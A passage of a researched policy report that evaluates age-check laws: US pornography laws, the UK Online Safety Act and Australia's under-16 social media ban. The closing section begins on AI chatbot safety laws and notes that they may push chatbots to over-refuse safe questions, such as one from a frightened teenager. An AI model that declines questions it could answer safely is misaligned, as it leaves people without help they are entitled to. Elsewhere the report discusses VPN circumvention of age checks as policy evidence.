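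Half of the measured time was spent on sites that ignored the laws, so the effect could grow if states forced those sites to comply. The Paxton ruling removed the main constitutional objection, and Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX. But upholding a law does not give a court jurisdiction over a foreign company. *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas* (McGrady, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas dismissed a suit brought on behalf of a minor because the court lacked jurisdiction over the foreign company behind the website.

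Texas found a way to act without the operator's cooperation. It had sued the owner of the site Motherless in 2024, and in the summer of 2026 it obtained a court order against the site's domain name. Verisign, the American company that runs the .com registry, then locked the name. To get it back, the owner must post a $9.14 million bond and check the ages of users in Texas (McGrady 2026, *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance*). No state had had a domain name locked in this way since the Paxton ruling. It could also work against other .com sites wherever their owners live, which would make ignoring the laws much riskier. But locking a name also cuts off adults in states and countries that never passed such a law.

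European governments may find it easier than US states to impose age checks on the Czech operator of XVideos. The operator had challenged France's rules, and in June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that France may, under certain conditions, require age checks from pornography sites based in other member states (Koever, 2026, *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen*).

Some states have instead put more pressure on Pornhub. When the company asked Louisiana to reconsider its law in the summer of 2026, Attorney General Liz Murrill refused and promised "even more accountability", without explaining how. Indiana had sued Aylo in December 2025, arguing that its block was inadequate because residents could still get in through a VPN. A state judge dismissed the case on November 18, 2026, according to XBIZ's *Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification*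 (2026). He held that the law did not require sites to defeat VPNs, and that Indiana's reading would force them to check people in other states and countries, which would burden far more speech than necessary.

Utah has tried to close that gap with a law that makes sites liable for minors who are physically in the state, even if they appear to be elsewhere. A federal court temporarily blocked this provision, finding that it probably interferes with interstate commerce. The case is on hold while Utah considers changing the law. Supporters of age checks, such as the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025), would rather have checks on devices as well as on websites.

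## The UK Online Safety Act: age checks, gated support forums and closed sites

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers much more than the American age-check laws. It applies to social media and forums without pornography as well as to pornography sites, and Ofcom, the national regulator, enforces it through investigations and fines. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American laws, check ages in Britain. But age checks have also appeared on forums where people discuss sexual assault, periods or quitting smoking, and some small forums have closed or cut back.

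### The duties in force since 2025

The Act counts everyone under 18 as a child. Its strictest rules concern "primary priority content", meaning pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders or gives instructions for them. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. In July 2025 similar duties began for services where users see each other's posts, such as social media, forums and many video sites. Any such service that children are likely to use must use age checks to keep primary priority content from them, unless it prohibits that content.

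Services must also protect children from a second category of content, which includes bullying, incitement to hatred and dangerous challenges. The Act does not require age checks for this category, but Ofcom recommends them where a service allows the material.

The age check has to be "highly effective", so a service cannot simply ask for a date of birth, as Facebook did under COPPA. Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including matching a photo to an identity document, checking a credit card, and estimating age from a face or an email address. Because an estimate from a face can be wrong, Ofcom wants services to set a "challenge age" above 18, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Anyone who appears younger than the challenge age has to prove their age in another way.

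### How many services check ages

Ofcom required figures from 32 services: 19 pornography services, 9 social media services and 4 dating services. They completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The 32 are not a representative sample, and the total does not show how many children the checks stopped. On average, 57.8 percent of users who completed a check were assessed as old enough. The others may have been children, or adults who looked younger than the challenge age, and Ofcom cannot tell how many of them later passed a second check.

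All ten of the most popular pornography sites in Britain now check ages. Of the top 100, 64 had checks by June 2026 and another 10 blocked British visitors, which left 26 open. When Ofcom grouped about 200 leading sites by their earlier traffic, around 90 percent of the busier ones had checks, compared with 25 percent or fewer of the quieter ones. There are so many quieter sites that the top 100 account for only somewhat more than 20 percent of British visitors to adult sites.

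Enforcement has persuaded many sites to comply. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services had introduced age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had also fined seven providers about £4.4 million in total. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The provider has since introduced checks.

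### What 701 children did online

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) recorded children's browsing directly, which the American studies did not. The researchers recruited 701 children aged 8 to 14 through their parents, installed tracking software on the children's phones, tablets and computers, and followed each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026.

In that time, 8 percent of the children (54) opened a pornography site for at least a second. Half of them visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4 percent of the whole sample, reached at least one site without a check and therefore most likely saw pornography. Visits were more common among older children, at 13 percent of those aged 13 or 14 compared with 5 percent of those aged 8 or 9.

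Sixty-five percent of visits lasted less than 10 seconds, and another 22 percent lasted 10 to 30 seconds. Ofcom suggests that many children ran into an age check and quickly moved on, perhaps in search of a site that would let them in. That is plausible, but visits to sites without checks were short too. On the two most popular of those sites, 58 and 75 percent of visits lasted less than 10 seconds. The averages in the last column, calculated from Ofcom's totals, show the same pattern.

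| What a visitor sees before an age check | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank page | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| Blurred images | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| Clear images without pornography | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| No check on the site | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Children's visits to sites with no age check were almost as short as their visits to sites that showed them a blank page. A short visit is therefore weak evidence that a check worked. The longest visits were to sites such as XVideos, where visitors can browse images before the check appears, so a long visit does not prove that a child got past the check.

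Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier phase of the study, before Pornhub introduced age checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, which is better evidence that its check kept them out. But four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first phase and visited no other pornography site. In the second phase he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one site with no age check. This is consistent with a child replacing Pornhub with other sites, but he was also older by then, so the law may not be the only reason for the change.

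Pornhub's age check may not have stopped everyone. About 15 percent of the children's 67 visits to the site lasted more than two minutes, a long time to spend on a page showing only an age check. In February 2026, near the end of the study, Pornhub added non-pornographic material to its landing page, which could explain some of the long visits.

Ofcom left one child out of most of the totals because that child accounted for more than half of the time all the children spent on pornography sites. The child visited seven sites of drawn or animated pornography on 23 of the 28 days, and none of them had an age check. Excluding this child gives a better picture of the typical child, but it also makes the gap in protection look smaller, because it lowers the share of recorded time spent on sites without age checks from well over half to about a quarter.

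The study's main weakness is that it cannot show whether fewer children visited pornography sites after the law took effect. The researchers changed how they recruited and screened children after the first phase, and Ofcom does not compare the two phases. The study also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, and on iPhones the tracking stopped if a child turned on a VPN. Some children may have behaved differently because they knew about the tracking software.

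Search engines helped children find pornography sites without age checks. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62 percent arrived from a search engine at least once. In May 2026, 33 percent of the first-page results in Ofcom's general pornography searches on Google led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. The Act requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography but does not require them to check ages. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom to make sites without age checks harder to find.

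### Where the visitors went

Ofcom also examined estimated traffic to 58 pornography sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Daily visitors to the sites that introduced checks in July 2025 fell sharply. Average traffic to the 17 sites that never introduced checks stayed broadly stable, although 10 of them grew. Traffic to one of those rose from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

Ofcom describes this as migration to sites without checks, but those 17 sites cannot have absorbed most of the lost visitors, because their average traffic barely changed. The other visitors may have stopped using adult sites, moved to thousands of smaller ones or hidden their location with a VPN. Across about 21,000 adult sites, estimated daily visitors fell by roughly a third. The data overstate the fall because they don't count people who were already connected to a VPN when they started browsing, but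 some of it is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47 percent of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began.

The British fall of a third and the 8 percent fall that researchers found in the American states cannot be used to work out how much more effective the British law is. The American figure measures minutes and includes people who evaded a block, while the British one counts visitors and misses many of the people who evaded one. One likely reason for the gap is that the largest sites all comply in Britain, while half of American viewing was on sites that ignored the laws.

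Ofcom concludes that age checks are effective on individual services when they follow its guidance, but not yet across the whole sector, because users move to sites without checks. The sector-wide finding is better supported, since 26 of the tracked children reached sites without checks. On individual services, the fall in traffic shows that checks deter people, but most of those people may be adults. The direct evidence about children is mostly short visits and the records of five children. Ofcom calls its findings early and gives no final verdict, though its summary, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), states more confidently that properly implemented checks "work".

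The results for social media are weaker. Before the July 2025 duties took effect, 70 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. Several months afterwards, 73 percent did. On a broader question, the share who said they had come across something inappropriate that upset them, scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29 to 24 percent. Four of the social media services Ofcom examined guess users' ages from their behaviour, and Ofcom suspects some of these services fail to identify many children. Even a service that knows a child's age can fail to remove or hide harmful posts, so better age checks alone might not change these figures much.

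### VPNs and other ways round the checks

Use of VPNs rose when the July duties began and has stayed high. Ofcom puts the number of daily users of VPN apps at 2.2 million, compared with 1.2 million before. It cannot tell how many of the new users are children or why people use the apps. Its surveys asked children directly:

| Answer | Age group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a VPN for any reason in the past six months | 11–17 | 25% |
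| Had used one in that time to reach content or features meant for older people | 11–17 | 5% |
| Knew how to get round a highly effective age check | 13–17 | 16% |
| Had done so in the past 12 months | 13–17 | 5% |

Ofcom says circumvention appears low but warns that children may not admit to it, so the two 5 percent figures are probably too low. They are also shares of all children surveyed, many of whom may never have wanted to see restricted material. If only one child in five had tried to see it, 5 percent of all children would be a quarter of those who tried.

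Another survey covered people aged 16 and over who had viewed pornography online. Among the 16- and 17-year-olds who still viewed it, 87 percent had used a VPN at some time. Many may have used it for something else, so the figure doesn't measure how many evaded age checks. But it suggests that most of the teenagers with the strongest reason to evade a check would know how. Children can also borrow an adult's account, or ask a parent or older sibling to complete the check.

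### How support forums ended up behind age checks

On July 25, 2025, Reddit, a large site of user-run forums, began asking British users for a photo of an identity document or their face before showing them material restricted to adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) collected reports from users that the restrictions also covered forums on sexual assault, periods, stopping smoking and LGBTQ+ support. Users also listed forums on poker, earwax and the study of flags.

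The Act does not name any of these subjects. Kelley (2026), in *Is the Online Safety Act censoring sexual health content?*, points out that no part of it classes educational material on sexual health as harmful. Ofcom notes that the Act's definition of pornography excludes posts that consist only of text, so a written account of a sexual assault is not pornography under the Act, however explicit. Such a post could fall under the strictest rules if it encouraged self-harm, but people go to support forums for help avoiding self-harm.

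EFF goes too far in arguing that the obstacles must be intended because the Act defines harmful content so broadly. Even Brown (2025), a journalist and fierce critic of the Act, acknowledges in *10 Examples of Absurd Fallout From the U.K.'s Online Safety Act* that the government did not explicitly order these restrictions, though she considers them an inevitable result of the system it set up. If the users' reports are right, the restrictions are over-compliance.

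Reddit hosts pornography as well as support groups, so it has to separate what children may see from what they may not. Ofcom found that five of the nine social media services it examined check users' ages only when they try to open something reserved for adults, which may be a whole channel or community. This spares most users a check, but it makes children's access depend on how the platform classifies its content. If a platform classes an entire forum as adult, a 15-year-old loses access to the harmless posts along with any that the Act covers.

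According to Kelley, automated moderation cannot reliably distinguish sexual-health information from explicit sexual content, and platforms seldom spend the time and money to do better. The smoking forum may have been misclassified for a similar reason, since a system that looks for mentions of smoking will find many in a forum for people trying to quit. Neither explanation is confirmed for the individual forums. But a platform that risks a fine only for showing too much has little reason to correct such errors quickly.

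An adult can still enter a gated forum after an age check, but many will not want to give a photo of their face or passport to read about sexual assault. Their caution is reasonable. Ofcom describes a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. On the five services that check ages only for adult material, a small share of users had completed a check, so any forum these services put behind an age check is closed to most adult users until they prove their age.

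The age check shuts teenagers out completely. A 15-year-old who has been assaulted and does not want to tell a parent could lose a place to read about what other people did after an assault. Other sources of help remain, such as charities and health services, but Kelley notes that young people often turn to the internet because they fear judgment or face long waits elsewhere.

### What is documented and what is not

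The best-documented mistakes involve news rather than support forums. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, tested what users who had not completed an age check could see and found that X and Reddit had restricted parliamentary debates on grooming gangs. X had also restricted a video of a man in Gaza searching rubble for his family's bodies, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. X lifted that restriction after the BBC asked about it.

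The evidence on support forums is weaker. EFF attributes its list to users. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, named forums on sexually transmitted diseases and safe sex but also described its information as reports. Brown repeats many of these cases and warns that she did not verify all of them. Several independent accounts name the same forums, so the restrictions probably existed in the summer of 2025. However, the accounts do not establish how long each restriction lasted or how many people turned back, and they cannot support claims that the Act has generally cut young people off from health information.

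### Small forums that closed

EFF reports that smaller sites, including forums on parenting, green living and gaming on Linux, shut down or stopped some of their operations when the law took effect. It does not name the sites, give a total or say which closed completely. The number of closures alone would not show how much support people lost, because a parenting forum can be a place to seek help in a way that a gaming forum usually is not.

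The Act affects even a forum about Linux, because its owner has to assess whether children are likely to use it. Ofcom expects most providers without highly effective age checks to conclude that children are likely to use their services. An owner who reaches that conclusion has further duties to protect children, even if nobody has ever posted pornography on the forum.

A forum that bans primary priority content and removes it does not need age checks to keep children from it. But Ofcom's code recommends age checks for a service that bans such content and is currently unable to remove it. A volunteer who runs a forum and cannot check every post in time can introduce age checks, find more moderators, block British users or close the site.

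Services that reported their costs to Ofcom typically paid about 6 pence per age check, so a forum with 2,000 members would pay about £120 to check everyone once. Most of these services also spent tens of thousands of pounds setting up the system. A small forum might find a simpler product, but a forum run by unpaid volunteers has little or no revenue, and its owner would still have to understand the rules and keep records. The owner can end the legal risk at no cost by closing the forum.

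Ofcom accepts that costs may be harder for small services to bear. Several organisations, including the Open Rights Group and a trade association for dating services, told it that costs had led services to leave the market or block British users. Ofcom points out that most of this evidence is opinion without figures. Age checks are also only part of the burden, so even good figures on their cost would not show how many forums closed because of the Act.

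The code recommends that a site keep children out entirely if its main purpose is to host material that encourages suicide, and one of Ofcom's early investigations concerned an online suicide forum. Restricting such a forum could save lives, but the same rules do harm if they also drive away the people who run forums where members talk one another out of suicide.

### Whether fewer people found help

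In June 2026 Kelley wrote that nobody had yet quantified the Act's effect on online information about sexual health. The closest figure comes from Ofcom's survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, in which 11 percent said they could no longer use something online that they had been able to use before. That could be a support forum, but it could equally be pornography or livestreaming, which the Act or the platform meant to restrict. In the same survey, 16 percent said they had seen less material that was upsetting or inappropriate.

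Researchers could measure the loss more directly. The American study of library filters in 2002 counted how many health pages each filter blocked. A similar test could use accounts that haven't passed an age check to try to open the same set of British support forums every month. It would show how many forums were behind a check, but not whether people who encountered one found help elsewhere or gave up.

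The Act may have backfired for people who lost a support forum and found no substitute. The evidence does not show how many such people there are, or whether the loss seriously harmed any of them.

### How Ofcom, the government and child-safety groups see it

Ofcom's guidance allows a general-purpose platform to check the ages of only those users who want to see material reserved for adults, rather than putting everything behind an age check. On this view, a platform that hides a forum about periods is complying poorly. But Ofcom mostly recommends stronger age checks, which do not correct a forum's wrong label. Ofcom also wants services to offer better appeals to users who fail a check. This would help adults whose age the system misjudged, but a 15-year-old whose age was judged correctly would still be shut out of the forum.

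Child-safety groups told Ofcom that the protections were too weak. Internet Matters, which advises parents, said children aged 9 to 17 were seeing only modestly less harmful content in most categories, and more pornography. The UK Safer Internet Centre, which runs a service for reporting harmful content, said 24 percent of its cases involved people under 18, and blamed weak age checks and minimal moderation. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the 24 percent figure shows that the problem persists but not whether the Act has reduced it.

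These groups and the critics of gated forums mostly describe different errors. A platform can hide a forum for assault survivors and still recommend violent videos to a child. Stricter age checks would not stop platforms from hiding support forums and might make that problem worse.

The government has decided to extend age checks further, and in June 2026 it announced a ban on certain social media services for under-16s. Ofcom supports stronger checks for the ban but says no single method removes the risk that people will get around them. Most of the public still supported the Act after the July 2025 duties began, though support fell from 80 to 69 percent in the first week, according to YouGov polling that Brown cites.

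### The Pornhub investigation

Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, introduced age checks in Britain in July 2025. According to Ofcom, it stopped accepting new British users from February 2, 2026, which shut out adults who had not registered by then. In May it introduced a system for some users that relies on other companies, including Apple, to signal that a user has already passed an age check, according to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026).

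A single age check on a phone could spare adults from giving identity documents to every site they visit, but a child might borrow an adult's phone. In *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, Burt (2026) describes a dispute over whether such checks meet the Act's standard.

On September 23, 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo had complied with its duty to keep children from pornography. According to InternetUA, Ofcom is concerned that Aylo may not have tested the new system enough before launching it. Ofcom will examine whether the checks are highly effective and whether Aylo properly assessed the risk that children would use the site, but not how Apple checks ages. Ofcom holds that a site remains responsible for its age checks even when another company carries them out. Ofcom began by gathering evidence, and if it provisionally finds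 a breach, Aylo can respond before the final decision.

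## Australia's social media ban for under-16s

Britain's 2025 rules restrict certain kinds of content, but Australia has gone further and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The ban, the first in any country, took effect on December 10, 2025. Most teenagers kept using the platforms in the months that followed. The early surveys therefore describe a weakly enforced ban and cannot show how teenagers are affected when they and their friends all lose their accounts.

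### What the law requires

The law covers services whose "sole or significant purpose" is to let users interact and post material, as the information scientist Lisa Given explains on Inforrm, a media law site. Messaging apps, games and services mainly for health or education are exempt. Each company must judge whether the law covers its service, and a court would settle any dispute. Before the ban began, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten platforms it considered covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick.

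These platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells them to find and remove existing accounts, stop children from opening new ones or changing their stated age, and offer fair appeals, according to the summary of its guidance in *Early days, early insights* (2026). Platforms can't rely only on the age a user declares, and a parent's consent makes no difference, unlike under COPPA. A company that fails to take reasonable steps faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face none.

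The ban applies only to accounts, so a 14-year-old can legally watch YouTube without logging in. Some of the "use" that surveys record is therefore legal.

### Surveys before and after the ban

The regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. It surveyed about a quarter of these families again in March and April 2026, and its results cover the 803 children who were still under 16. The share who had used at least one of the ten platforms in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The share with an account fell more, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent.

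Use fell less than account ownership because most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms without them. About 13 percent of the children had an account before the ban and none three months later, but only 3 percent had stopped using the platforms. The other 10 percent watched without logging in or used someone else's account. Over the same period, 5 percent of the children gained an account.

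Half of the children who still had an account (50.2 percent) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Among them all, 37.1 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, 18.2 percent said an age check had got their age wrong, and only 7.4 percent had used a VPN. Much of the continued use therefore seems to result from platforms failing to comply with the ban rather than children evading it. The two explanations overlap, however, because children could give several reasons and a platform may not have questioned a child who had already entered a false birth date.

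The survey had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once. The children were also a few months older when they were surveyed again, which would normally increase their use of social media, so the ban's effect may be somewhat larger than the measured fall.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal The BMJ, surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 just before the ban and three months later. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

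A simple difference-in-differences calculation on these figures would suggest that the ban reduced daily use by 18 points. But older teenagers may follow a different trend, so Barnes and colleagues also used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in use at the age limit. Teenagers just under and just over 16 should otherwise be much alike, so a jump would suggest that the ban had an effect. The researchers found no clear evidence of a jump, but their sample was small and came largely from New South Wales, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

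A later survey also suggests little change. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that researchers questioned 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

### Why the estimates range from 5 to 27 percent

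The most widely quoted estimate of how many teenagers obeyed the ban comes from Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*. The team, led from the University of Chicago, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026, including 228 aged 14 or 15. Of the younger group, 63.8 percent had used a banned platform in the past week. The researchers had no survey from before the ban, so they assumed that without it the younger teenagers would have used the platforms as much as the 16- to 18-year-olds, of whom 87.1 percent had done so. They then calculated

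share complying = 1 − 63.8 / 87.1 = 27%

The researchers call these teenagers "compliers", although the law places no duty on teenagers. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Social media use rises with age, and comparing the younger group only with 16-year-olds, 81 percent of whom had used a banned platform, would give 21 percent. Comparing it with Americans aged 14 and 15 gives 35 percent.

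The same formula makes it easier to compare the three studies.

| Measure | Comparison figure | Under the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in four weeks, ages 10–15 (eSafety Commissioner) | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |
| Daily use, ages 14–15 (Barnes and colleagues) | 78% | 69% | 12% |
| Had an account, ages 10–15 (eSafety Commissioner) | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| Any use in one week, ages 14–15 (Bursztyn and colleagues) | 87.1% | 63.8% | 27% |

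The first three rows compare children with their own answers before the ban, while the last row compares them with older teenagers. The regulator's measure of use also includes children who watched just one YouTube video in four weeks without logging in. Because 73.6 percent of the children had used YouTube, that measure could hardly have fallen far. The regulator also asked about each platform separately, which may have prompted children to remember more use than the Chicago survey's single question about all ten did.

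The law restricts accounts, so the fairest test of it is the share of children who have one. The ban may have cut that share by about a fifth in three months.

### Why teenagers wait for one another

A teenager who leaves social media loses touch with friends who stay, so she has much less to miss if they leave too. In the Chicago survey, 42 percent of the teenagers still using social media said they did so partly because their friends did. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought that relatively many of their five closest friends still used banned platforms, 80.9 percent used them too, compared with 36.5 percent of the rest. Friends tend to be alike, so the difference does not prove that they influenced one another.

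The same ban can lead to very different results if teenagers wait for others to leave. In a hypothetical school year of 100 pupils, 15 will stay off social media whatever the others do, and 15 will never leave. The other 70 will stay off only if at least 60 of the 100 are off.

If enforcement removes 27 pupils, the 12 of them who wanted company see that far fewer than 60 are off and find a way back, so the number off settles at 15. But if enforcement removes 65 pupils at once, all 70 who wanted company are content to stay off, and the number settles at 85. Both outcomes are stable because no pupil has a reason to change once the school year reaches either one.

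The better outcome cannot last if too many pupils are hard to persuade. Suppose 40 of the 70 will stay off only if at least 90 pupils are off. Even if 85 start off, those 40 return, which leaves 45. That is too few to keep the other 30 off, so they return too and the number falls back to 15. A short crackdown would then have no lasting effect.

Australia may resemble this second case. In a companion survey, Bursztyn and colleagues asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would too. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 62 to 68 percent, depending on the question's wording. The answers implied that compliance could be stable only at about 15 percent, so the researchers expected it to fall from 27 percent.

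That forecast was less reliable than it sounds, because the 15 percent figure comes from asking what a typical person of the same age would require. When the researchers asked 43 teenagers about their own requirements, with people their age as the reference group, the stable outcome was 28 percent, almost exactly the level already observed.

Compliance did fall, to 6 percent among the 792 teenagers whom members of the team surveyed in June 2026, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), gives about 5 percent. Compliance also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers whom the team had surveyed both times. Half of the teenagers surveyed in June said they had left at least one platform and then returned when they realised that most others were still using social media as usual.

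This fits the theory, but the change is suspiciously large. The share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used a banned platform in the past week rose from 64 to 92 percent in about two months. If the researchers used the same formula as before, 6 percent compliance means that about 98 percent of the comparison group, older teenagers whom the ban does not cover, had used one, up from 87 percent. Something other than friends returning would then have to explain part of the rise. The regulator planned its own six-month survey for June and July, and its larger sample should provide a useful check.

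Concern about popularity may also reduce compliance. In the first companion survey, 44 percent of respondents said that teenagers who complied were less popular, and only 5 percent said they were more popular. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest running campaigns to change such attitudes and replacing outright bans with time limits. Two of the researchers hold shares in a company that develops digital wellness tools, though the company had no role in the research.

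### Which harms researchers have measured

**Movement to other apps.** The regulator found that the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent. Daily online gaming rose from 26.4 to 29.0 percent, and use of Pinterest, which was not on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. But use of Reddit, which was on the list, also rose, and children reported using social media as often as before. Most seem to have added messaging to social media rather than switched to it. The survey cannot show that the ban caused the increase, and more messaging is not necessarily worse. One parent said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the ban and set up a WhatsApp group.

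Downloads of smaller apps such as Lemon8 and Rednote surged when the ban began, according to Given. Three months later, only 1.9 percent of the children in the regulator's survey had recently used Lemon8, and 0.8 percent had used Rednote. How often children used AI chatbots did not measurably change.

In a study that Given cites, only 26 percent of under-16s said the ban had significantly affected them. Among the teenagers whom the ban had restricted, 51 percent reported a significant drop in their access to news. If the two groups are the same, about 13 percent of all the under-16s in the study lost much of their access to news, by their own account.

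**Loss of contact.** Before the ban, 43.8 percent of the children in the regulator's survey expected it to affect them negatively. Three months after it began, 19.9 percent said it had, 11.5 percent said it had affected them positively, and 65.4 percent noticed no effect. The main complaint was that communicating and feeling connected had become harder. In the Chicago survey, teenagers who had stopped using the platforms reported more boredom and more trouble keeping up with friends than those who had not. They also reported less pressure to check their phones and more time with family and friends than the others did. The two groups may have differed before the ban.

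Average sleep quality, self-esteem and psychological distress did not change in the regulator's survey. These averages are weak evidence about children who lost all their accounts, because most of the children they cover had kept their accounts or never had any.

**Isolated and LGBTQ teenagers.** It is plausible but untested that the ban cuts isolated and LGBTQ teenagers off from people like themselves. The regulator's first results do not report on LGBTQ children separately, and only 11 of the 803 children studied were trans or gender diverse. The regulator plans to study isolated and LGBTQ teenagers later if its samples are large enough. On platforms that allow viewing without an account, teenagers may still be able to read a support group's posts, but they cannot ask the group questions.

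**Help from adults.** Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share unaware of this use rose from 23.3 percent in the first survey to 33.3 percent in a later one. Among parents of children aged 10 to 12, it rose from 35.4 to 49.1 percent. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume the law has ended it. Publicity before the ban may also have made parents unusually attentive during the first survey. The regulator warns that parents who do not know what their children are doing online may miss chances to help. That worry is reasonable, but the surveys did not measure whether children sought help or reported abuse.

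Children who use false ages may also lose the protections that platforms give younger users, as they did on Facebook. The surveys show that false ages are common, but they don't show what happened to the children who used them.

The ban therefore had little effect on most children. The strongest argument that it backfired is that a minority lost their accounts while their friends kept theirs. Those children missed out socially and didn't get the benefit of everyone leaving together.

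### The government's case

The number of closed accounts is a poor guide to how many children left social media. Platforms removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts soon after the ban began and another 310,000 by March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *70% of Australian minors still use social media*. Crooked Timber's *The social media ban that wasn't* calls the first figure "almost certainly bogus" because it implies two to four accounts for each child affected. The figure is not impossible, since some children have several accounts. In the regulator's survey, 34.7 percent of children who had used an account of their own just before the ban said a platform had closed one of their accounts because of it.

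Meta removed about half a million of the first 4.7 million accounts taken down. By December 2026 it had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Some of these may belong to children who signed up again after losing an earlier account.

The government also argues that the ban is "a cultural change that will take time", in the words of a spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. It has compared the ban to a minimum drinking age. Children's attitudes have begun to change. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. About two thirds of parents still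 support the ban.

On this view, the children who matter most are those who have not yet joined social media. Some parents hope the ban will keep younger children off, according to The New York Times' *Australia's Social Media Ban Is Floundering* (2026). Bursztyn and colleagues agree that children who have never had an account may be easier to keep off. But if younger teenagers copy older ones, each new group of 14-year-olds will still want to join. In the companion survey, 15-year-olds said that almost four in ten of their classmates were 16 or older and so allowed to have accounts. It will take years to find out which influence is stronger.

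### Enforcement and the countries that followed

In March 2026 the regulator reported that some platforms let children repeat an age check until they passed, and it began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty to A$99 million. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would also let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

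By October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report described in Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026). The law also faced legal challenges, including one from Reddit. A year after the ban began, many under-16s were still believed to be using social media, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026).

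By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were moving towards similar laws without waiting for better results from Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

Britain plans to restrict gaming sites as well as social media, and to bar under-18s from romantic or sexual AI chatbots. It expects to issue the first regulations by the end of 2026 and aims for full enforcement in spring 2027, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. The government has also proposed a curfew from midnight to 6 a.m. for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could opt out.

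Purba and other researchers argue in BMJ Group's *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others* that the effects of such bans will depend on how governments implement and enforce them. Stricter enforcement in Britain could spare teenagers some of the isolation reported in Australia, because more of their friends would leave at the same time. It would also cut off many more teenagers who rely on social media for support. Australia's first year offers little evidence on either effect. The Australian regulator scheduled its 12-month survey for November and December 2026, just as Britain was due to issue its first rules.

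## AI chatbot safety laws and the incentive to refuse

Account bans control who may use a service, and laws on AI chatbots also control what the service tells its users. American states began passing such chatbot laws in 2025, after families blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. The laws are meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide and to direct people in crisis to human help. But a company can often comply by having its chatbot tell users less. This could lead to over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines questions it could have answered safely, such as one from a frightened teenager.

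### The deaths and lawsuits behind the laws

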